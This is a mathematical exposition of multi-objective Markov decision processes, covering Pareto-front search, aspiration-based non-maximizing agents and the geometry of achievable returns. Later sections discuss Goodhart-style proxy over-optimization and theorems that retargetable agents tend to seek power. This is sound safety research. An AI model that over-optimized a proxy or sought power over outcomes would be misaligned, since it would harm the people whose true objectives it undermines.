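Choosing these weights from a regular grid wastes effort because a range of weights can lead to the same vertex. Luo and Pappas give an example in which a sensor observes an unstable mechanical system and decides at each step whether to transmit its estimate over an unreliable channel. The two metrics are the average estimation error and the share of steps with a transmission. When 30% of transmissions succeed, every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1 gives the same optimal policy.

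Optimistic linear support, the method that Li and colleagues use for comparison, picks each new direction where the known points leave the most room for improvement. In the two rooms, w = (1, 0) gives B and w = (0, 1) gives C. The next direction is (3, 1), which is perpendicular to the segment between B and C and gives both points a score of 2. Solving the planning problem for (3, 1) also gives a maximum of 2, so no achievable return lies beyond the segment, and the Pareto front is complete after three planning problems.

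To construct all of V, the same procedure must also use directions with negative weights. In the plane, solving each planning problem either finds a new vertex or confirms an edge, so a polygon with N vertices requires about 2N planning problems, apart from ties. In higher dimensions, the number of faces to confirm can grow much faster than the number of vertices, on the order of N^⌊k/2⌋ in the worst case.

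### Walking along the edges

Two deterministic policies at the ends of an edge of X need differ in only one state. Li and colleagues use this to explore the Pareto front locally:

1. Solve one planning problem with positive weights to find a first vertex on the front.
2. Compute the returns of all |S|(|A|−1) policies that differ from the current one in a single state, and discard those that another of them beats.
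3. Form the convex hull of the remaining returns and the current vertex, and keep the faces at that vertex that lie on the front.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new vertex on these faces.

In the two rooms with w = (1, 1), the first vertex is C, which scores 4/3. Changing the action in room 1 gives (0, 0), and changing it in room 2 gives B, which is better than (0, 0) on both metrics. The edge from C to B is perpendicular to the weight vector (3, 1), whose entries are both positive, so the edge is on the front. B leads to no new vertices, so the search ends after two rounds, one for each vertex on the front.

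The local search works because any point of X can be reached from a vertex by adding non-negative multiples of the edge directions at that vertex. R preserves these sums, so V lies within the cone that starts at the vertex's return and is spanned by the directions to its neighbours' returns. Therefore, if changing the policy in a single state never improves w·v, no other policy does.

With three or more metrics, knowing the vertices is not enough to identify the front. Li and colleagues found a process with only four states and three actions in which a vertex lies on the front but none of the larger faces around it do. Their test uses the directions at right angles to the largest faces. A smaller face is on the front exactly when the directions of the largest faces that meet there can be combined, with non-negative coefficients, into a vector with only positive entries. For example, suppose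 two faces with directions (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3) share an edge. Neither face is on the front, because each direction has a negative entry, but the edge is, because the directions sum to (2, 2, 2).

The convex hull in step 3 gives the correct planes but may cover only part of a face. If a face is a quadrilateral, the policy at the corner opposite the current vertex typically differs from the current policy in two states, so the local hull contains only a triangle. The triangles from the four corners eventually cover the face. With four metrics, a face can be a three-dimensional box, and the pieces at its corners leave out the middle. To get the full face, a program must merge the pieces that lie in the same plane or hyperplane.

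### When neighbouring policies differ in one state

The result that neighbours on the boundary of V differ in one state requires a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Even then, it holds only "almost surely", that is, for all transition probabilities and rewards except a set of volume zero.

The two-room example violates the condition on the start, because the agent always begins in room 1. This caused no error in the search above, but it can if less time in room 2 is better and more moves are still better. The front is then the edge AC. If the search starts from "always stay", a change in room 2 has no effect, because the agent never gets there, and a change in room 1 leads to B. The edge AB then appears to be on the front, although C is better than B on both metrics. The other policy at A, "stay in room 1, move in room 2", has C as a neighbour.

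An exception to the "almost surely" condition is just as easy to construct. Let the agent start in room 2 with probability 1/10, and let the metrics be the time in room 1 and the time in room 2. V is then the segment from (19/20, 1/20) to (9/20, 11/20). Its ends come from the policies "stay in room 1, move in room 2" and "move in room 1, stay in room 2", which differ in both rooms. A tiny random change to the rewards would almost certainly remove this exception. But people who write reward tables by hand use zeros, ones and rewards that sum to a fixed total, so such exceptions are more common in practice than one might expect from the words "almost surely".

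### How fast the edge search runs

Li and colleagues compared their edge search with a method that evaluates every deterministic policy and then computes the convex hull. They used three metrics, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, so the exhaustive method had to evaluate between 3,125 and 5,764,801 policies. The edge search found every face of the front in all cases. Its running time stayed manageable, while the exhaustive method's rose steeply with the number of actions. Li and colleagues call this rise exponential, but for a fixed number of states the number of policies grows polynomially with |A|.

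Li and colleagues compared the edge search with optimistic linear support on problems with four metrics and, again, 5 or 8 states. Both methods were fast on the smallest problems, but the running time of optimistic linear support rose much more quickly as the problems grew. The edge search was also faster on every grid world they tested, though they kept the grids small so that optimistic linear support could finish.

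They attribute the advantage partly to solving only one planning problem instead of one per vertex, but their own estimates do not fully support this. They estimate that solving a planning problem takes about |S|⁴|A| + |S|³|A|² operations and that evaluating one policy takes about k|S|³. The edge search evaluates |S|(|A|−1) neighbours at each vertex, which takes about k|S|⁴|A| operations. For a few metrics and no more actions than states, this is of the same order as solving a planning problem. By these estimates, most of the saving must come from not having to compute new directions and compare them with all earlier ones, as optimistic linear support does. The work of making these comparisons grows with the square of the number of vertices.

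In some problems, the structure of the good policies can shorten the walk. In the sensor example of Luo and Pappas, the state is the time since the last successful transmission, up to a maximum. An earlier result, which requires the channel to be reliable enough for the system, implies that every vertex on the front is a threshold policy that transmits once this time reaches a certain value. The only neighbours of a vertex worth checking are then the policies with the next lower and next higher thresholds, and computing the returns of the threshold policies is enough to draw the front, without solving any planning problem. Luo and Pappas also added a penalty that rises nonlinearly with the transmission rate. The lowest total cost was then on an edge between two vertices, where a search over weighted sums would not have found it.

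### Vector linear programming

The search can also take place in X by solving a vector linear program, which maximizes several linear functions at once, here the k entries of Rx. Its solutions are the efficient points, whose returns lie on the Pareto front. Mifrani and Noll use this form for problems with a fixed number of steps, partly because the vector version of the dynamic programming equations, unlike the single-reward version, does not reliably produce efficient deterministic policies.

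The efficient points form a union of faces of X, which is usually not convex. The union is connected, however, so a search that moves between adjacent efficient vertices can find all the efficient vertices. Each step requires testing whether a vertex x° is efficient. A standard test is a linear program that maximizes the total improvement over all metrics among points x in X with Rx ≥ Rx°. The vertex is efficient exactly when this maximum is zero. For B in the two rooms, an improvement would need v₁ and v₂ both to be at least 1/2 and one of them to be larger, which the inequality 3v₁ + v₂ ≤ 2 rules out.

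This method lists policies that a search in V would skip. If the metrics are again the time in room 1 and the time in room 2, all three vertices of X are efficient, because more time in one room always means less in the other. Only A and B give endpoints of V; C gives (2/3, 1/3), which lies between them. The longer list is useful for finding every deterministic option but adds unnecessary work if only the shape of V is needed.

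### A simplex inside V

An agent with a fixed target does not need the whole of V, just a few policies whose returns surround the target. Dima and colleagues begin with a recursion for the exact sets. For each action a in state s, the possible future totals are

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · (f(s,a,s′) + V(s′)),

where f(s,a,s′) is the vector of changes in the metrics on that step and V(s′) is the set of totals achievable from s′ on. The sum adds sets by adding every combination of their points. V(s) is then the convex hull of the sets Q(s,a) for all actions. Since no state repeats, the recursion can work backwards from the end. But a weighted sum of polytopes can have many more vertices than any one of them, so the exact sets may become unwieldy after a few steps.

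Dima and colleagues therefore replace V with a simplex, the convex hull of the returns of k+1 deterministic policies. With two metrics, this is a triangle. The same policies span a simplex in every later state, and the agent can use these simplices to update its target as it goes. However, the simplex may leave out part of V, including part of the aspiration set. In the two rooms, the triangle is V itself, but if V were a quadrilateral, a triangle with any three of its corners would leave out part of it.

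The search for policies starts with an achievable point inside the aspiration set and a random direction. Backward induction then constructs a deterministic policy whose return lies approximately in this direction from the point. Each later direction is the average of the directions from the returns found so far to the point, which steers the search toward the side not yet covered. Once there are k+1 returns, a linear program checks after each new policy whether their convex hull contains the point. If it does, the program also identifies k+1 policies whose returns are enough to enclose the point.

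They conjecture, without proof, that the expected number of policies this takes grows only in proportion to k. They base this partly on experiments with random tree-shaped environments, with two actions and two possible next states at each step, and partly on a calculation for the case where the returns lie in independent, uniformly random directions from the point. In that case, the expected number is exactly 2k + 1, or five policies for two metrics.

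A comparison with coin tosses explains this number. The probability that n random directions all lie on one side of some plane through the point equals that of getting fewer than k heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. The search stops when the directions no longer lie on one side, so the number of policies minus one behaves like the number of tosses until the k-th head, which is 2k on average.

Uniform directions are a reasonable guess for a point deep inside V, but not for one near the boundary, where most policies have returns on the same side of the point and the few on the other side are harder to find. The directed search should help, although the calculation doesn't estimate how much.

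If a linear program over X is practical to solve, the search is unnecessary. The program that tests whether the target is achievable adds only k equations to the flow equations, so if the target is achievable, the splitting procedure can turn one of the program's solutions into a mixture of at most k+1 deterministic policies.

### Learning without a model

All these methods require the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi et al., 2019) treats the case where the agent has to learn by trial and error and its expected return should lie in a given convex set. It frames the problem as a repeated game in which one player chooses weights and the other responds with a policy learned for the resulting single reward. The final policy is a mixture of these learned policies. Dima and colleagues estimate that getting within ε of the set may take on the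 order of 1/ε² rounds of learning. If their conjecture holds, the number of rounds for their method would depend on k instead of ε.

A simple version of the game for a single target v* shows where 1/ε² comes from. Let v̄ be the average return of the policies so far, and learn the next policy for the weights w = v* − v̄. If the target is achievable, the new return v satisfies w·(v − v*) ≥ 0. Let eₙ be the sum of the differences between the first n returns and v*, which is −n·w. Then eₙ·(v − v*) ≤ 0, and

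|eₙ₊₁|² = |eₙ|² + 2eₙ·(v − v*) + |v − v*|² ≤ |eₙ|² + D²,

where D is the largest distance between two points of V. After n rounds |eₙ|² is at most nD², so the average return is within D/√n of the target. For the target (1/4, 1/2), starting from A, the next policies are C and B, and the average of the three returns is (5/18, 1/2), already within 1/36 of the target. If the target is not achievable, the game eventually reaches weights for which even the best policy scores less than the target, and those weights are a certificate.

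Later work aims to satisfy constraints throughout learning, rather than only reach a target set in the end. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy their agent tries during learning satisfies the constraints on expected cost. The agent uses optimistic estimates of the rewards and pessimistic estimates of the costs. After T episodes, it averages the occupancy measures of its policies and follows the policy recovered from that average, whose shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks like 1/√T. The agent must know one policy that strictly satisfies all constraints, along with that policy's costs. Without this knowledge, it may violate the constraints during an initial phase, but the total violation stays bounded as T grows.

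Averaging occupancy measures requires a table with an entry for every state-action pair. Grontas and colleagues point out that many safe learning methods also rely on averaging, which is a problem when a neural network represents the policy, because averaging network parameters does not average the network's behaviour.

The constraints cut X down to a smaller polytope, so the set of safe return vectors is still a polytope. However, we can't find its Pareto front by deleting the unsafe part of the old front. If the time in room 2 may not exceed 1/4, the whole front from B to C is unsafe, and the new front is the single point (1/4, 3/4), the return of "move twice, then stay forever". This point is not on the old front because "always move" is better on both metrics.

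## Where a non-maximizing target can lie

An achievable target lies either in the relative interior of V or on its boundary, which consists of its proper faces. A policy that meets a boundary target maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics that differs between policies, while a policy that meets an interior target maximizes no such sum. The interior is therefore the natural place for a non-maximizing agent's target. Whether such an agent is also safer is a separate question.

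### Boundary and interior

For a weight vector w, let c be the highest value of w·v over V. The points with w·v = c form a supporting hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions. All of V lies on one side of the hyperplane, which touches V along the face for w. This face is proper whenever w·v varies over V.

A policy whose return lies on a proper face therefore maximizes w·r for some w such that w·v is not constant over v in V. A return in the relative interior lies on no proper face, so a policy with that return maximizes no such reward. A return v is in the relative interior if and only if, for every other return u in V, the segment from u to v can be extended slightly past v without leaving V.

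Suppose first that for every u in V, the point v + ε(v − u) is also in V for some small ε > 0, and that w·x is not constant over x in V. If v maximized w·x over V, some u in V would have a lower value than v. Then v + ε(v − u) would have a higher value than v, which is a contradiction.

Now suppose that, for some u in V, no point v + ε(v − u) with ε > 0 lies in V. Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define V, and these points satisfy the equations because u and v do. So at least one of the inequalities, w·y ≤ c, fails for arbitrarily small ε > 0. Since v satisfies this inequality, w·v = c, and the failure beyond v means that w·y increases from u to v, so w·u < c. Therefore w·y is not constant on V and reaches its maximum at v, and w·y = c is a supporting hyperplane of V at v.

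The policy "move twice, then stay forever" has return (1/4, 3/4). The line from B = (1/2, 1/2) through this point continues to (0.2, 0.8), which violates v₂ ≤ 3v₁. The policy's return satisfies this constraint with equality, so the policy maximizes the reward with weights w = (−3, 1), which gives +1 for each move and −3 for each step in room 2.

The policy's individual actions must be optimal too. Let u(s) be the highest return for w·r that the agent can get starting from state s, and define the slack of an action as

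δ(s,a) = u(s) − (1−γ) w·r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′),

with the sum running over the next states s′. The slack is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when a is optimal in s. By the same calculation as for the dynamic programming bounds, a policy falls short of the maximum by

Σ δ(s,a) x(s,a) / (1−γ).

The shortfall is 0 only if the policy spends no time on actions with positive slack. A policy with zero shortfall therefore takes only optimal actions in every state it visits, even if its choices depend on the whole history.

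With w = (−3, 1), u is 0 in room 1 and −1 in room 2. Only staying in room 2 has positive slack, so the shortfall is 2x₃. Every policy that achieves (1/4, 3/4) must leave room 2 as soon as it arrives, but has some freedom in room 1, where both actions are optimal. In contrast, the uniformly random policy's return, (1/4, 1/2), is in the interior, so this target doesn't exclude any action in either room.

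### Why the boundary is larger than the Pareto front

If more of both metrics is better, the Pareto front of the two rooms is the side BC, with weights (3, 1). The other two sides are also part of the boundary, but their weights have opposite signs. On AB, with weights (1, −1), the agent spends as much time in room 2 as possible for the number of moves it makes. On AC, the weights are (−3, 1), and the agent makes as many moves as possible for the time it spends in room 2.

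The corner A, with return (0, 0), minimizes both metrics, so "always stay" is as extreme as "always move", although many people would call it doing nothing. The geometry doesn't show whether an extreme is harmless or harmful.

Luo and Pappas prove that the Pareto front lies on the boundary, and that each vertex on the front is optimal for some strictly positive weights. Their definition of the boundary assumes that the polytope has full dimension, and the boundary result depends on this. If the metrics are the time in room 1 and the time in room 2, V is a segment and every return is on the Pareto front. A return in the middle of the segment is optimal only for multiples of w = (1, 1), for which all policies tie.

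### Point targets, aspiration sets and minimum requirements

A point target in the polytope of achievable expected returns is either on its boundary or in its interior. An aspiration set can contain both boundary and interior returns, and then the agent may meet it by maximizing.

| Target in the two rooms | Boundary returns that meet it |
|---|---|
| v = (1/4, 1/2) | none |
| 0.2 ≤ v₁ ≤ 0.3 and 0.4 ≤ v₂ ≤ 0.5 | none |
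| v₁ = 1/4 | (1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) |
| v₁ ≥ 1/4 | all of BC and parts of AB and AC |

If any policy meets the requirement w·v ≥ c, then every policy that maximizes w·v also meets it. An upper limit on w·v below its maximum rules out these policies, but may still allow others whose expected returns lie on the boundary, as in the third row of the table.

An aspiration set needs at least d + 1 linear inequalities to exclude the entire boundary of V, where d is the dimension of V. With d or fewer, some direction within the affine hull of V can be followed indefinitely without violating any of them. Moving in that direction from an acceptable return in V therefore leads to a boundary point that is also acceptable. In the two-room example, the minimum is three inequalities, which form a triangle inside V.

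The second row of the table uses four inequalities to describe a square. An agent could choose the return in this square with the most time in room 2 and still not maximize any weighted sum over V.

The shopping example of Dima and colleagues sets only an upper limit on the cost, so it allows the lowest possible cost. Their method also accepts targets for probabilities, such as at least α for each desirable event and at most β for each undesirable one. All these limits are one-sided, so if any policy meets them, some policy on the Pareto front does too.

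With a single metric, an agent that aims for "at least e" is a satisficer, meaning it accepts any sufficiently good result. Dima and colleagues point out that their agent may start as a satisficer and later become unable to maximize. As it acts, it replaces its aspiration interval with new intervals for later states, shrinking them where necessary. The upper end of a later interval can then be below the highest total achievable from that state.

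### How the choice of metrics changes the verdict

When time in room 2 is the only metric, the return of "always move" (C) is 1/3, which is inside the interval from 0 to 1/2. Adding the share of moves as a second metric makes the same policy's return a corner of the triangle, because the policy moves as often as possible.

Adding metrics can move a policy's return from the interior to the boundary, but a return already on the boundary stays there. If a policy's return is on the boundary, the policy maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics whose value varies between policies. When we add metrics with weight 0, the policy still maximizes that sum, so its return is still on the boundary. Removing metrics therefore keeps an interior return in the interior.

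If every entry of x were a metric, V would be X itself. Every deterministic stationary policy would then be at a vertex, so even a very cautious one would count as a maximizer. Calling a policy non-maximizing is therefore informative only relative to a list of metrics, which should include the quantities that would be dangerous to push to an extreme.

An occupancy measure x in the relative interior of X always has a return in the relative interior of V. If its return were on the relative boundary of V, x would maximize some weighted sum of the metrics that varies across policies. Each metric is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so x would also maximize a varying weighted sum of those entries, which no point in the relative interior of X can do.

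The converse fails. If the only metric is the time in room 2, a target of 1/3 is in the interior of V. The occupancy measures that meet this target form a segment in X from P = 1/3 A + 2/3 B to C, and both ends of the segment are on the boundary of X.

Requiring a policy to be in the interior of X would be poor for safety, because such a policy takes every available action in every reachable state with positive probability, including any action that should never happen. If room 2 contained a switch that floods the house, a sensible policy would be on the face of X where the agent never touches the switch. Similarly, if the number of floods is one of the metrics, its ideal value is 0, the lowest possible, so the best targets are on the boundary of V.

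### Distance from the boundary

If a target is close to the boundary, a small error in the transition probabilities can make it unachievable, so some distance from the boundary is useful. But the distance depends on the units. In the two rooms, the distance to the nearest side of V is 0.126 for the target (0.3, 0.5) and 0.095 for (0.3, 0.6). If we measure the share of moves in a unit ten times as large, the distances become 0.020 and 0.029, so the second target is farther from the boundary.

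Changing the units never moves a target from the interior to the boundary, because it stretches V and the target together. For the same reason, it doesn't affect most of Dima and colleagues' method. The exceptions are the search for reference policies, which uses angles, and some safety criteria, such as the total variance. Li and colleagues mention a related problem, that a metric with very large numbers can dominate a weighted sum even if its weight is small.

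For each inequality of V, we can divide the target's slack by the largest slack that any point in V has in that inequality. The smallest of these ratios is a measure that does not depend on units. It is 0.3 for the target (0.3, 0.5) and 0.25 for (0.3, 0.6). If V is a triangle, the ratios are the weights that give the target as a mixture of the three corners. These weights sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/3.

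### Goodhart's law and the boundary

Some of the evidence for connecting boundaries with harm comes from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which studies agents that optimize a proxy reward that only approximates the true one. As the agent optimizes the proxy harder, the true return often rises at first and then falls.

Their explanation uses the boundary of X, not V. Suppose the agent starts in the interior of X and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the two rewards, measured within the space of X, is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits the boundary, it must turn and continue along a face. The true return may fall there, but only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction perpendicular to that face.

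To show the whole effect in the two-room example, let the proxy be the share of moves, and let the true objective be the proxy minus four times the share of time in room 2. The agent starts with the uniformly random policy.

| Point on the path | Return (v₁, v₂) | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random policy | (1/4, 1/2) | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Path reaches the boundary of X | (1/4, 3/4) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
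| Proxy at its maximum (C) | (1/3, 1) | 1 | −1/3 |

On the first stretch, the agent moves more often without spending more time in room 2. At the boundary, it no longer stays in room 2 after entering. It can then move more often only by leaving room 1 more often, which increases its time in room 2. The two rewards are about 61 degrees apart, and the proxy is about 53 degrees from the perpendicular to the face, so the condition for a fall holds.

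Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in grid worlds of up to 14 by 14 cells, random processes of up to 512 states, and tree-shaped environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and used blends of the two as proxies for one of them. They controlled how hard the agent optimized by changing how random its behaviour was. The true return ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure comes from random rewards in small, fully known environments, and proxies written by people could go wrong more or less often.

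They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. The agent stops when the proxy return increases, per unit of distance moved in X, by less than sin θ times the length of the proxy reward projected onto the space of X. In the two rooms, that length is 1 and θ is 61°, so the threshold is about 0.87. The proxy return increases at a rate of 1 on the first stretch and about 0.80 on the second, so the agent stops at the bend between them.

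In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall in every case, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. Losses were uneven in the random processes, where the average was about 10% but the median was about 0.1%. The guarantee does not hold if θ is too small.

This supports limits on optimization, but it supports interior targets less than it may seem to. In the two rooms, the rule stops on the boundary, at the return of "move twice, then stay forever". The true objective reaches its maximum, 0, at another corner, "always stay". Every objective that varies over V is highest somewhere on the boundary, so the boundary is harmful only where the agent reaches it by maximizing the wrong objective.

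A target for the proxy also behaves differently from early stopping. If the agent only has to make moves on 3/4 of its discounted steps, its time in room 2 can be anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12. The true objective then ranges from −1/4 to −11/12, and the low end of that range is much worse than the −1/3 that full maximization of the proxy gives. Early stopping does better because it fixes the route as well as the proxy value. Adding a target for the time in room 2 would solve the problem, but only someone who already knows this time matters would add it.

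### The coin-flip objection

An agent can hit an interior target by randomizing between two extreme policies. Suppose the only metric is the share of time spent in room 2. The policy "move in room 1, stay in room 2" (B) maximizes it, and "always stay" (A) minimizes it. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected share of 1/4, the middle of the achievable interval. This lottery neither maximizes nor minimizes the metric, but in every run the agent behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer. If B were dangerous, the lottery would offer little reassurance, because the agent would still follow B half the time.

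Adding more metrics does not remove the problem, because every point of V is a mixture of vertices. In the two-room example with both metrics, the agent can pick one of the three corner policies at random at the start of each run, so every run still follows an extreme policy.

The objection fails if the expected harm is a weighted sum of the metrics, because all policies that meet the target then have the same expected harm. It matters when extreme runs do disproportionate harm. Suppose the harm in a run is the square of the share of time in room 2. The coin flip gives an expected harm of 1/2 · (1/2)² = 1/8. An agent that stays in room 1 for one step, then moves to room 2 and stays there, has a share of exactly 1/4 in every run. Its harm is 1/16, even though it has the same occupancy measure as the coin flip.

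One reply is to require more than the right expectation, such as low variance between runs. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions whose own aspirations are close to the current aspiration, which tends to keep the variance down. Their agent randomizes at each step rather than once at the start. With one metric, it mixes a freely chosen action with one that shifts the expected total the other way, and it makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible. Whether this avoids extreme runs depends on how the agent chooses the actions.

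Another reply is to make the extreme outcome a metric. If a metric is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of that event. An agent that must keep the probability of a dangerous result at or below 1% cannot flip a fair coin to choose between a dangerous policy and a harmless one. However, the designer has to recognize the danger in advance.

### Power-seeking without maximization

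Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise a different doubt about agents that do not maximize. By power they mean, roughly, the ability to reach many outcomes. Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and end up with a cherry or an apple.

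Suppose the outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. For each of the six possible orders, we can compare the probabilities of survival and death. The first two rows of the table follow Turner and Tadepalli's example, and the third applies the same count to a target with an upper limit.

| Rule for choosing an outcome | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
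| Highest utility | 4 orders | 0 | 2 orders |
| Random outcome with utility of at least 3 | 2 orders | 4 orders | 0 |
| Random outcome with utility between 3 and 7 | 4 orders | 0 | 2 orders |

Survival has the advantage because it leads to two outcomes and death to only one. If a rule favours death for some utilities, swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes the rule favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choice in this way. They prove that if one set of options contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reorderings of any utility function make the rule favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one.

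The theorem covers every rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. These rules include maximizers, minimizers, satisficers that choose at random among options above a threshold, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options. They also include choosing at random among options whose expected utility falls within an interval, so the theorem still applies when the target is moved into the interior.

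Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their result is not worrying. The agent's goals may match human interests, its decisions may not be retargetable, or they may be retargetable only over single actions, not final outcomes. They also say that their results do not prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world. The theorem is based on counting reorderings of a utility function, and a designer does not choose a goal by shuffling utilities at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how much such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence.

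A designer can also use a rule that depends on more than expected utility. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for choosing actions, including one that discourages the agent from entering states where it could make the future very unpredictable. The theorem does not apply to such a rule, but this alone does not guarantee that the rule avoids power.

The two papers differ most clearly on random choice. Dima and colleagues regard it as a useful safety measure in itself, since a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That is plausible if few acceptable actions are harmful. But if most options that meet the target involve gaining power, as Turner and Tadepalli's count would suggest in some environments, an agent choosing at random will usually pick one of them.

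## Which policies remain once the target is fixed

A target usually leaves the agent a choice of policies. If the only metric is the time in room 2 and the target is 1/3, the agent can meet it by always moving, or by leaving room 1 with probability 1/2 at each step and then staying in room 2 forever. It moves on every step under the first policy, but on only a third of its discounted steps under the second. The preimage of the target contains both policies, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

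### The preimage as a slice of X

The preimage of a target v* is the set of all x in X with Rx = v*. These equations define an affine subspace, and the preimage is the intersection of that subspace with X, so it is also a polytope.

For v₁ = 1/3 in the two rooms, let q again be the probability of moving in room 2. The flow equations then give

x = (1 − q, 1 + q, 1 − q, q) / 3, with q between 0 and 1.

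This is the segment from P = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) to C. The agent moves in room 1 with probability (1 + q)/2, and its share of moves is (1 + 2q)/3. If the target also specifies the share of moves, it determines q, so only one point remains.

A preimage is always convex in X, but the corresponding set of stationary policies may not be. Suppose the only requirement is to move on half of the discounted steps. The agent can do this by always moving in room 1 and never in room 2, or by moving with probability 2/5 in room 1 and always in room 2. If it averages the action probabilities of these two policies, it moves with probability 7/10 in room 1 and 1/2 in room 2, and so moves on 7/11 of the discounted steps instead of half.

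### How many dimensions are left

For a target in the relative interior of V, the preimage has dimension dim X − dim V. The proof starts by finding a point of the preimage in the relative interior of X. Let x̂ be the occupancy measure of the uniformly random policy, with return û. Because v* is in the relative interior of V, the point v′ = v* + ε(v* − û) is still in V for some small ε > 0, so some x′ in X has the return v′. The weighted average

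x° = (x′ + εx̂) / (1 + ε)

has the return v*. It is also positive wherever x̂ is, which puts it in the relative interior of X.

From x°, we can move slightly in any direction d that keeps the flow equations satisfied, and the return stays the same exactly when Rd = 0. The directions within X form a space of dimension dim X, and R maps this space onto the directions within V. By the rank-nullity theorem, the directions with Rd = 0 form a space of dimension dim X − dim V.

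A target on the boundary lies in the relative interior of exactly one proper face G of V. All occupancy measures that achieve it lie in the matching face F of X, the set of points whose returns are in G. By the same argument within F, the preimage has dimension dim F − dim G. This is at most dim X − dim V, because every direction within F that leaves the returns unchanged is also a direction within X. For example, when the share of moves is the only metric, a segment of occupancy measures achieves each target strictly between 0 and 1, but only C achieves the target 1.

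In larger processes, fixing a target lowers the dimension only slightly. With ten reachable states and three actions in each, X has dimension 20, and the preimage of an interior target for two independent metrics has dimension 18.

### How much randomization a target requires

Some points of the preimage need far less randomization than others. Let x be a vertex of the preimage, and let F now be the smallest face of X that contains x. The dimension of F is the number of actions that x uses beyond one per visited state. If this number were larger than dim V, R would map some nonzero direction d in F to 0. Then x + εd and x − εd would both achieve the target for small ε, and x would lie halfway between them, which is impossible for a vertex. A vertex of the preimage therefore uses at most dim V ≤ k extra actions.

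So with two metrics, the agent needs to randomize in at most two states, even if there are thousands. In the two rooms with v₁ = 1/3, the vertex P uses one extra action and C uses none.

By the same count, constraints can force a stationary policy to randomize. Suppose the agent should spend as much time in room 2 as possible while moving on at most 1/4 of its discounted steps. The only deterministic stationary policies that satisfy this limit never leave room 1. The agent achieves the best return within the limit, (1/4, 1/4), by moving out of room 1 with probability 1/3 and then staying in room 2. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) cites Altman for this need to randomize and gives it as the reason for working with occupancy measures. An agent with a clock can avoid randomizing here by staying in room 1 for one step, moving, and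 then staying in room 2.

Similar bounds hold with infinitely many states. Piunovskiy and Zhang consider undiscounted problems with an absorbing state, non-negative costs and J constraints on expected total cost. If policies with infinite occupancy measures are not optimal, then under mild conditions some optimal solution is a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies.

*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, October 2025) studies the preimage itself. The paper assumes that the expected time to absorption is finite, and proves that each extreme point of the preimage for k metrics is a mixture of at most k + 1 deterministic stationary policies. Some "chattering" stationary policy, which chooses in each state among the actions of those k + 1 policies, has the same occupancy measure. The proof shows that every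 line meets the set of occupancy measures in a closed and bounded piece, and applies a general theorem about slices of such sets.

For finite processes, this condition is weaker than the limit on extra actions, because a mixture of k + 1 policies may use k extra actions in every state. If the agent may start in either room, an equal mixture of "always stay" and "always move" uses two extra actions, one in each room, so it can't be a vertex of the preimage for a single metric.

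In atomless models, where no single state has positive probability at the start or after any transition, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that the extreme points of the preimage are exactly the deterministic stationary policies that achieve the target. As in their proof for the whole set, they change a randomized policy at a single step to get two variants that average to it. Here they shift the action probabilities one way in some of the states where the policy randomizes and the opposite way in the rest, choosing the two parts so that the effects on all metrics cancel and both variants achieve the target. This construction fails at P because the agent randomizes only in room 1, and a single room can't be divided into two such parts.

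### A secondary criterion turns the agent into a maximizer

An obvious way to choose within the preimage is to optimize something else. Let c be a secondary reward with one number per state-action pair, and suppose that x has the largest value of c·x among all points of the preimage. Then there are weights λ, one per metric, for which x maximizes

c·x + λ·Rx

over the whole of X. The agent behaves as if it had no target and maximized the secondary reward plus a weighted sum of the metrics.

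To prove this, we add the criterion c·x to the list of metrics. The pairs (Rx, c·x) form a polytope in k + 1 dimensions, defined by finitely many inequalities α·v + βz ≤ b, where v = Rx, z = c·x, and each equation counts as two inequalities. At the chosen point, z can't rise while v stays at v*, so some inequality with β > 0 holds with equality. Dividing this inequality by β gives λ = α/β.

Suppose the agent should move as little as possible while spending 1/3 of its time in room 2. The best point is P, where v₁ = v₂ = 1/3. The tight inequality is v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0, so the agent maximizes metric 1 minus metric 2. The trade-off rate is λ = 1, because each additional unit of time in room 2 requires one additional unit of moves. This rate need not be unique. If the agent should instead move as much as possible, the best point is C, which maximizes v₂ + λv₁ for every λ between −3 and 3.

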